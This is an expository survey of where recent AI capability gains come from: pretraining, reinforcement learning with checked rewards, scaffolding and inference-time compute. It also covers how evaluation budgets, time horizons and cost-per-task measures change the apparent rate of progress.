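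Pretraining still matters in this table. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher, though neither is a reasoning model. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one point, leaving about 21 points that came from something other than pretraining. Kaplan attributes large gains of this kind to reinforcement learning, which hardly changed the loss. However, o3 also reasons at length before it answers, so the 21 points include the benefit of extra inference-time compute.

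## Gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training

OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers or writing programs that must pass tests. This kind of training has become the largest part of post-training, but developers also improve finished models in cheaper ways.

### Learning from checked attempts

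Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical set-up. The training software picks 48 mathematics problems, and the model writes 16 attempts at each. An attempt is a chain of reasoning followed by a final answer. A program compares the answer with the known one and gives the attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then calculates

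advantage = reward − average reward of all attempts at the same problem

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so a right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the right attempts slightly more probable and the wrong ones slightly less. It then repeats the process thousands of times on other problems.

If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Khatri and colleagues therefore drop a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. A developer who wants to continue training needs harder problems.

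Only the final answer affects the reward, so training reinforces whatever reasoning tends to lead to right answers. Attempts that split the problem into parts, check a result or abandon a failed approach succeed more often, so training makes these behaviors more common. Longer reasoning lets a model carry out more steps, because it does a limited amount of calculation for each token but can build on what it has already written. The reasoning can become long enough to make training unstable. In most of their runs, Khatri and colleagues cut it off after about 12,000 tokens and made the model answer.

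When reinforcement learning gives one score for thousands of tokens, the model has very little to learn from, whereas pretraining gives feedback on every token. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. Developers can also reward intermediate steps, but a model that judges those steps uses extra compute, as *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out. The advantage of reinforcement learning is that the model can find solutions nobody wrote down.

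### Training environments

Developers train a model as an agent in an environment that combines a task, a simulated workplace and a grader. For a programming task, the environment might contain a copy of a software project with a bug, a terminal for running commands and a set of tests. The model reads files, makes a change, runs the program and tries again if there is an error, perhaps dozens of times before the grader scores the result. *Relax* (2026), which describes software for this kind of training, notes that attempts vary greatly in length and that environments respond at unpredictable speeds. Both make it harder to keep all the chips in use.

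The Chinese company Xiaomi trained a coding agent in about 120,000 environments. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the agent also improved at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Smaller developers can use public environments. Contributors released more than 500 on one site within a few months, according to *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on an open model with more than 100 billion parameters.

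Building environments takes a lot of human work. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* points out that estimates of compute usually leave out the cost of choosing tasks and designing rewards. If a developer doubles its compute and also builds much better environments, an analyst who sees only the compute will overestimate its effect.

### Scaffolding and the 2023 study

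Scaffolding is the software, tools and memory around a model. A simple scaffold prompts the model to divide a job into sub-tasks, saves the list, gives each sub-task to a separate copy of the model and stores the results for later steps. Scaffolding doesn't change the model's parameters, so users can add it after release.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain as a common measure for scaffolding and other post-training methods. Its data came from other researchers' papers, which usually allowed only a lower bound on the gain. In one of these papers, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model chose the best. This did better than a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution. Training the larger model had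 taken about 26 times as much compute, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 or more on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
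| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that tests and revises its own code | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 times |
| Training on human examples and ratings | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods in the study had gains above 5 on at least one benchmark, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the gains are narrow. The figure of 3,900 measures how much people liked the model's responses, which is what the developers had trained the model to improve. One calculation gave a gain of over a million on a mathematics test for a model trained further on scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues considered this implausible, and a number that large may only mean that extra pretraining hardly helps with the test. The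 measure doesn't work for tasks that a model can't do at all without a scaffold, such as running a chemistry experiment.

Scaffolding and reinforcement learning have since become harder to separate. The coding company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model with a simulated version of the scaffold and tools it would later use, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The INTELLECT-3 team instead kept its scaffold minimal so that the model would learn to manage its own context through reinforcement learning. In both cases, training teaches the model skills that a scaffold might otherwise supply. Adding the 2023 gains from scaffolding to those from reinforcement learning would therefore count some of the improvement twice.

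### The value of the first reasoning models

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI applied the same measure to reasoning models in 2025. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three mathematics and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, the multiplier ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on.

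Ho and Berg used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without "extended thinking", to separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. They assumed that it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Kaplan published nearly identical pretraining losses for the two models in 2026, which fits this assumption. The improvement from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking is the gain from training. With extended thinking, the improvement combines both gains, so dividing it by the first leaves the gain from longer reasoning. The two gains were about equal, so if the total were a factor of 10, each would be a factor of about 3.2.

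Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. Ord plotted scores against the number of tokens and found the older model only slightly below the trend for the newer one. He concludes that most of the improvement came from longer reasoning, which used up to about 30 times as many tokens. But reinforcement learning taught the model to use those tokens well, so splitting the credit equally between training and longer reasoning may understate reinforcement learning's importance as a cause, even if it overstates the gain from training at a fixed length. The split matters mainly for cost, since a developer pays for training once and for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

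The estimate of 10 is also uncertain because Ho and Berg had few data points and because they ignored improvements in pretraining methods, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small. They also used benchmarks with easily checked answers, which favour reasoning models. In a wider comparison, only about 10% of benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning models hardly improved on tests of creative writing or of guessing where a photograph was taken.

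### A curve with a ceiling

The value of the first reasoning models doesn't tell a developer what the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning will achieve. To predict this, Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems kept out of training, R₀ is that share before reinforcement learning, and C is the compute used for it. A is the value R would approach with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

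Suppose a model starts out solving 30% of problems, the ceiling is 60% and B is 1. The model solves 33% of problems at a tenth of C_mid, 45% at C_mid, 57% at ten times C_mid and 59.7% at a hundred times C_mid. The second tenfold increase in compute adds 12 percentage points, and the third adds less than 3.

The team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) to test this. In the longest run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model, the team fitted the curve to scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict scores over the next 50,000. The actual scores closely matched the prediction. This makes the formula useful for choosing between methods, especially because some methods that did better in short runs had lower ceilings.

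Changes to the recipe could raise the ceiling or only help the model reach it sooner. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe, but removing it from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. As with the Transformer ablations, the benefit of one part depends on the others. Allowing longer reasoning slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A much larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the smaller model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

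A performance ceiling in these experiments applies to one model, one training recipe and one set of problems. The main runs went through about 52,000 mathematics problems repeatedly, and the test problems came from the same collection. If the curve flattens, that doesn't mean reinforcement learning as a whole has reached its limit, because developers can add new tasks or start from a better pretrained model.

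Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* (2026) that Cursor found that lowering the model's pretraining loss improved the results of reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute, which should make large runs easier to plan. It also notes that few studies of this kind exist so far.

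### Ord's exchange rate

Ord estimated the returns to additional compute from charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models. In the charts for o1, a 100-fold increase in inference-time compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore raised the score by about half as much, so going from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute.

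A later chart for o3 fits this rule, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. The rule also implies that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves results about as much as using three times as many tokens at inference. Consistent with this, OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 matched o1's results with about a third of the tokens.

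Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, and earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times more inference-time compute has a similar effect. Applying his exchange rate, Ord makes an educated guess that reinforcement learning would need a million times more compute to match one of those steps.

Developers still found reinforcement learning worthwhile because they began with so little of it. The cost of the next tenfold increase depends on how much a developer already uses:

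| Reinforcement learning compute as a share of pretraining compute | Increase in total training compute from ten times more reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 3.75% | 1.33 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |

Khatri and colleagues give the 3.75% figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached about 100% by July 2025. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and he expected at most one or two more cheap increases.

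Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning often helps by making longer output useful, but is cautious about the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the compute values from the original o1 charts, so Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points. Methods have probably improved since then too. The reply notes that the recipe from Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method from DeepSeek. If OpenAI doubled its slope too, the 10,000-fold increase would become 100-fold. But the comparison comes from much smaller runs, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's method had a slope as low as GRPO's.

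Epoch's reply also notes that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference-time compute. For those tasks, the gain from reinforcement learning can't be expressed as an equivalent increase in inference-time compute.

### A one-time gain or a continuing one

Ord's argument implies that part of the recent progress came from a one-time rise in reinforcement learning's share of training compute. If his inference about GPT-5 is right, OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute about 100-fold between the announcement of o1 in September 2024 and the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Once this compute matches pretraining compute, it can't keep growing much faster than total training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year for the largest runs. If each tenfold increase continued to bring the same benefit, the yearly gain from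 scaling up reinforcement learning would then fall to about a third of what it was, because fivefold growth is about a third of 100-fold growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration to 2024, some of which could therefore be temporary.

The case for continued gains rests on better methods and new tasks. Epoch's reply to Ord argues that much of the effort since o3 went into extending reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and programming, so developers may not have exhausted even those two areas. The INTELLECT-3 team thought its model was still getting high returns when training ended. *Introducing Composer 1.5* provides more direct evidence. Cursor trained this model with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, using the same pretrained model. Post-training took more compute than pretraining had, and performance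 on coding problems was still improving.

Composer 1.5 shows that gains can continue after the two kinds of compute become equal. It is weaker evidence of how much the next increase would bring, because Cursor measured the improvement on its own benchmark and works in one area where results are easy to check. Smaller developers can also copy methods and tasks that the leaders have already tried, so high returns for them don't guarantee high returns at the frontier.

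Kaplan seems to expect substantial further gains from reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, he warns that a limit on pretraining loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This would hardly be a concern if he expected few further gains from it. But the rise in capability during 2026 isn't clear evidence for his view, since Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster that year.

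Outsiders can't tell from released models alone whether gains came from more reinforcement learning or from better methods. Suppose two companies improve their benchmark scores by the same amount in a year. One increased its reinforcement learning 100-fold without changing its recipe, while the other increased it only 5-fold and built better training environments. The first company's progress will slow once it can no longer afford such increases, but the second may be able to continue.

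To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how much compute each model used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, and how it scored at several points during training. They would also need to know when the recipe or the environments changed, and how much the developer paid people to build tasks. Anthropic's published company-wide compute figures can't replace these records for individual models. Kaplan's limit of 10^26 FLOPs for most of the year's Claude models gives only an upper bound on the compute used for reinforcement learning. If a model took 9 × 10^25 FLOPs to train, reinforcement learning could have used more than half of that, or only a tenth, which would leave room for further increases that add little to the total.

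## Gains from spending more compute at inference

A finished model can produce better results without further training if the user lets it use more compute on each task. OpenAI's o3 outperformed GPT-4o partly because it used more compute on each task. The benefit depends on the task and on how the user divides the compute.

### One long attempt or many short ones

Serial use puts the compute into a single attempt. The model reasons for longer, tests its work and corrects mistakes, and each step builds on earlier ones.

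Parallel use spreads the compute over many separate attempts and then selects one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 2%, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success, and a hundred attempts give about 87%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose the 2% is an average over a hundred problems, and the model always solves two of them and never solves the other 98. A hundred attempts at each problem would still leave its score at 2%. A model's average benchmark score therefore can't simply stand in for p.

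The user must also be able to recognise a successful attempt. A program's tests or a proof checker can do this, but many tasks have no such check. A majority vote only works if the right answer is the most common one, which is unlikely when the model finds it 2% of the time. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can organise scattered information, combining three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra by vote or by consensus tripled the number of tokens used and hardly changed the score. Picking the best of the three using the reference answer added 4.5 points, but new problems have no reference answer.

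Two papers from 2024 made these methods prominent. Brown and colleagues, whom METR quotes in a survey of capability metrics, sampled up to thousands of answers per problem. The share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising as the number of answers grew by four orders of magnitude. When no program could check the answers, voting and similar ways of choosing one stopped improving after several hundred answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Snell and colleagues found that extra inference-time compute could help more than a larger model on hard reasoning tasks. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to a limit that differed between tasks.

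A straight line on such a chart is weak evidence of productive reasoning. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that blind repetition produces a similar line. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 attempts, 45% after 30 and 87% after 100, which looks nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI's o1 probably did better than blind repetition, but we can't tell by how much from its published charts.

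### Tests with larger budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has made the most detailed measurements. Evaluators usually stop an agent at a fixed number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) set much higher limits and recorded how scores changed as agents used more tokens. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. AISI doesn't state whether this gain is relative or in percentage points.

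Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. An evaluator who capped the budget below 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve these tasks.

In earlier cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) explains this smooth rise by looking at individual tasks. A model that can do a task tends to need a similar number of tokens each time, so its chance of success climbs steeply around that number. The number differs between tasks, so each increase in the budget lets the model complete a few more of them. This also explains why many short attempts can't always replace a long one. If a task takes 5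 million tokens, ten attempts that stop at 1 million will probably all fail.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, ten times on each task from public benchmarks. When a run became too long for the model to read at once, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half of the runs it learned after each answer whether it was right.

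The benchmarks cover command-line jobs (TerminalBench), changes to real software projects (SWE-Bench Pro), research-level mathematics (FrontierMath), expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical conversations (HealthBench). The last two columns compare one long run with ten short ones that share the same total budget:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Raised to | Gain, points | One long run | Ten short runs |
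|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are compatible with AISI's 25% figure. Evaluators already allow many millions of tokens on those benchmarks, so most of the improvement comes before the usual limit. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were large on average but varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

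All six models stopped improving on HealthBench before 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model in a medical conversation has no such check. Ten short runs still did much better than one long run on this benchmark, probably because they counted as a success if the grader rated any one of them above a fixed level. The model therefore didn't have to choose its best answer. McFadyen and colleagues also found that models often gave a good medical answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A patient who sees only one answer would benefit less than the table suggests.

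Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model resubmit answers raised its success by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't. A scientist with an unsolved question can't provide that feedback, so the 9-point gain is the better guide for such work.

Splitting a token budget across ten short runs worked better than one long run only when each short run had enough tokens to make progress. This took a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 5 to 10 million on TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models gain less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, which suggests that recent models have become better at recovering from their own mistakes.

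### Longer tasks and the measured time horizon

AISI also compared the number of tokens a task requires with the time it takes a skilled person. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, it used the successful run that took the fewest tokens, from any model. The number of tokens grew in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

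AISI illustrates this with round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures rise much faster than the fitted power implies. A task that takes a human 60 times as long should take at most 60 times the tokens, but AISI's figures rise a thousandfold from a minute to an hour, so the fitted power is the better guide. The fitted power may still be too low, because the data exclude unsolved long tasks that would take an enormous number of tokens.

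A fixed token budget affects the longest tasks most. The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates an attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI measures a model's time horizon as the length of cyber task it completes 80% of the time, counting only successes within a token budget. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens this horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The horizon therefore grows 7-fold with a 20-fold increase in tokens, or about 57% for each doubling.

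The number of tokens a task needs grows no faster than the time a human needs for it, so if running out of tokens were the only obstacle, the horizon would have grown at least 20-fold. The models must therefore also fail at long tasks for other reasons, such as sticking with a wrong approach.

Newer models gain more from a large budget, so the budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. An older model that can only do short tasks rarely runs out of tokens, while a newer one often reaches the limit in the middle of a long task. Take an invented older model with a horizon of 15 minutes at the small budget and 30 minutes at the large one, and suppose that a year later the best model has AISI's 2 and 14 hours:

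| Budget | Older model | Newer model | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 8-fold | 4.0 months |
| 50 million tokens | 30 minutes | 14 hours | 28-fold | 2.5 months |

On a logarithmic scale, growth is 60% steeper at the large budget than at the small one, which is close to the difference AISI found for models released over the past year. AISI had previously estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the small budget, using models released since late 2024. If the same difference held over that whole period, the doubling time at the large budget would be 2.9 months.

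Both figures are real rates of progress. The rate at the small budget matters to someone who can spend little on each task, while the rate at the large budget matters to a government worried about well-funded attackers.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can train a model with less compute and partly compensate by using more at inference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting training compute by 90% requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute for similar performance.

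Ruiloba Portilla found a similar rate in benchmark results. One group of models needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while a group with about ten times as much training compute needed 111,000. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but his token counts give a factor of 14.

Inference compute probably increases less in FLOPs than in tokens, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters, so generating 14 times the tokens would take only four to five times the inference compute. Developers with larger training runs may also have better data and methods, which would make training compute look more valuable than it is.

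Whether it is worth using less compute in training and more at inference depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a smaller training run saves 9 × 10^24 FLOPs, but each answer then takes an extra 3 × 10^16 FLOPs. The extra inference compute would cancel the saving after 300 million answers. A laboratory with a few thousand difficult research questions would keep almost all of the saving, while a company with hundreds of millions of users would soon use more compute than it had saved.

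The exchange between training compute and inference compute also has limits. In every half-year of Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, although that number was usually higher for newer models. Training compute probably has a similar limit, since a heavily trained model that has to answer at once can't use everything it has learned. On a plot of training compute against inference compute, the line joining combinations that give equal performance is therefore shaped roughly like an L. A developer can exchange one kind of compute for the other near the corner, but hardly at all along the two arms.

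OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b show that extra inference compute can substitute for training compute better on some tasks than on others. OpenAI released both models on the same day and trained the larger one with about nine times as much compute. The larger model scored higher at every reasoning setting. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which is easier. Inference compute is therefore the poorest substitute on some of the hard tasks where a developer would most want to use it.

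Extra tokens also help little if the model has chosen the wrong approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents tasked with post-training another AI model. Extra tokens improved results on easier benchmarks, but on a mathematics competition, about 14 million extra tokens led to only one more correct answer, which could easily be due to chance. The agents spent the tokens refining their initial strategy instead of looking for a better one.

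These limits matter for proposals to cap training compute. MIRI, for instance, proposes to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOPs. If inference could replace training without limit, a company could stay under the cap and make up the missing capability by using more compute at inference. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that such a cap would still restrict what models can do, but that governments should account for the possible gain from inference when they set it.

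### Paying more for the same task or for a larger one

AI companies now use far more inference compute per task than they did before reasoning models. If this increase explains most of the recent progress, the progress can't continue for long, because the models would soon cost more to run than the people they are meant to replace.

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that the cost of running a model can rise for two reasons. The model may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be using more compute for tasks of the same size. Dividing the model's cost by the human cost of the same task separates the two.

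For example, suppose a person costs $120 an hour and last year's model did a one-hour task for $3, or 2.5% of the human cost. These are possible results for this year's model:

| Model and task | Model's cost | Human cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model, one-hour task | $3 | $120 | 2.5% |
| This year's model, four-hour task, same share | $12 | $480 | 2.5% |
| This year's model, four-hour task, higher share | $120 | $480 | 25% |

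If this year's model costs $12 to use, the cost has quadrupled only because the task is four times as long, and the same kind of progress can continue. If it costs $120, its cost as a share of the person's has risen tenfold, and another fourfold rise in that share would make the model as expensive as the person.

Greenblatt expects a model's horizon to grow roughly in proportion to spending at first and then level off. Where results are easy to check, he thinks a further doubling of the horizon might take, for example, eight times the compute. Better models mainly extend the range over which growth is proportional, so they can do longer tasks at the same fraction of what a human would cost. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts illustrate the idea with made-up data and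 are not evidence for it.

Ord takes the opposite view and has two arguments for it. The first is his comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its presumed base model. In Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he splits the improvement into what the newer model gains at the older model's length of answer and what it gains from writing more:

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length, points | Gain from longer reasoning, points | Share from longer reasoning |
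|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Both models answered the same questions, so the longer answers can't be due to larger tasks. This is the best evidence that progress came from using more compute for the same work, although it comes from a single pair of models.

Ord's second argument, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), concerns agents. He used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to calculate what each model costs per hour of human work. At their cheapest points, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs were much higher near the longest tasks a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 for two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon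 of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord compares this to Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than practical.

Ord calls this moderate evidence and is puzzled by the high costs of OpenAI's models, which METR had estimated from the prices of o1. A more basic problem is that the chart uses a spending limit rather than the cost of a typical task. A model with a two-hour horizon also completes some eight-hour tasks, and the limit must be high enough to cover them. Dividing that limit by two hours therefore overstates the hourly cost of a two-hour task. In METR's published run data, successful attempts near each model's 50% horizon cost roughly 3% as much as a person, with no upward trend across models. Models probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks, so the true share may be higher, but the lack of a trend supports Greenblatt's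 view.

The AISI results also favor his account of the period since early 2025. The number of tokens needed for a task rises no faster than the time a human needs for it, at least for the successes that used the fewest tokens. On tasks that models could already solve, newer models used fewer tokens than older ones on four of the six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues analyzed, and no benchmark showed a significant increase. Most of the improvement came from solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably. The cyber horizon also doubled every 4.7 months at a fixed 2.5 million tokens, so growth in the number of tokens can't explain that progress.

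Most of the first reasoning models' gains probably came from longer answers to the same questions, while later progress on agent tasks seems to have come mostly from better models that take on larger tasks. Even where a high price is necessary at first, it may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, according to Epoch AI.

Gains can't be divided exactly between better models and larger budgets. Suppose an evaluator tested the invented older model above at 2.5 million tokens and the newer one at 50 million. The horizon would rise from 15 minutes to 14 hours, a factor of 56. Changing the model first attributes a factor of 8 to the model and 7 to the budget. Changing the budget first attributes 28 to the model and 2 to the budget. The split depends on the order because part of what makes the newer model better is that it can use the larger budget.

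### Scoring ability against expenditure

AISI and McFadyen et al. recommend that evaluators report a curve of performance over a range of budgets instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can achieve. Reporting the curve makes comparisons fairer, but readers still have to decide which point on it matters.

METR (2026) proposes choosing that point by comparison with people. Let s_A(x) be the score an agent reaches with an expenditure of x dollars, and s_H(x) the score a person reaches with the same amount. The expenditure horizon is the largest x for which

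s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Up to a certain budget, an AI agent does at least as well as a person for the same money, but above it the person does better. This tends to happen because agents usually make quick progress at first and then slow down, while people improve more steadily.

METR tried the expenditure horizon measure on the nanoGPT speedrun, where it estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Suppose an agent must spend four times as much to double its improvement, reaching 4% for $2,500, 8% for $10,000 and 16% for $40,000. At METR's estimate, a 16% improvement would also cost $40,000 in human labor, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $40,000.

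The agent saves the most money well below its horizon. For $10,000, it achieves an 8% improvement that would cost $20,000 in human labor, and METR lists this maximum saving of $10,000 as a separate measure. Beyond $10,000, each additional dollar buys more improvement from a person than from the agent, so a company could start with the agent and then switch to its engineers, if they can build on the agent's work.

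The horizon has no finite value if the agent is better at every level of spending, and it becomes unstable if the two curves have similar slopes near the crossing. In the example, an agent that made 10% more progress for the same money would have a horizon of $48,400, which is 21% higher. The expenditure should also include everything the work requires, because an agent that runs hundreds of experiments may spend more on them than on its own tokens.

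METR's survey doesn't recommend one measure for every purpose. If performance soon levels off as the budget grows, a single score at a reasonable budget is enough. If agents beat people at every budget, evaluators can still compare how much agents and people would cost to achieve the same result.

Measuring a whole curve takes many tokens. One evaluation that Jorgensen and colleagues describe runs a model five times on each of 107 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, which could take up to 27 billion tokens per model. They found that curves fitted to 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, could distinguish successive generations of models. Predicting which new tasks the next generation will solve was much harder, so evaluators will still need some very long runs.

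## The falling price of a given level of capability

The cost of an agent's work depends on how many tokens it uses and the price of each token. Companies that sell access to models publish their token prices, so outsiders can track the cost of a given result without knowing how the developer trained the model. Prices also reflect efficiency gains that training estimates miss. For example, a developer can train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Training then takes more compute for the same capability, which looks like a loss of efficiency, but each answer becomes cheaper.

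A price also includes the seller's markup:

price of a task = tokens used × running cost per token × markup

Better algorithms can lower the number of tokens and the running cost, better chips lower the running cost, and competition lowers the markup.

### What makes an answer cheaper

The most direct way to cut costs is to use a smaller model of equal ability, which a developer can get through better data, longer training or distillation. Mixture-of-experts models also reduce the number of operations per token.

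Other methods reduce the time chips spend waiting for memory. To generate a token, the chips must read the parameters the model uses. A hypothetical dense model with 100 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, so chips that read 4 terabytes a second can generate at most 20 tokens a second for a single user. Batching processes many users' requests together, so reading the parameters once produces a token for each user. A batch of 50 could raise the total to 1,000 tokens a second, unless the arithmetic or the memory for each user's earlier text becomes the bottleneck first.

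Lower-precision arithmetic stores each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the amount of data the chips must read, but rounding too coarsely makes the model less accurate.

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then adds one of its own. If it has a 70% chance of accepting each drafted token, a four-token draft yields an average of 2.8 tokens per pass instead of one. Speculative decoding works best with small batches, when the chips have spare arithmetic capacity.

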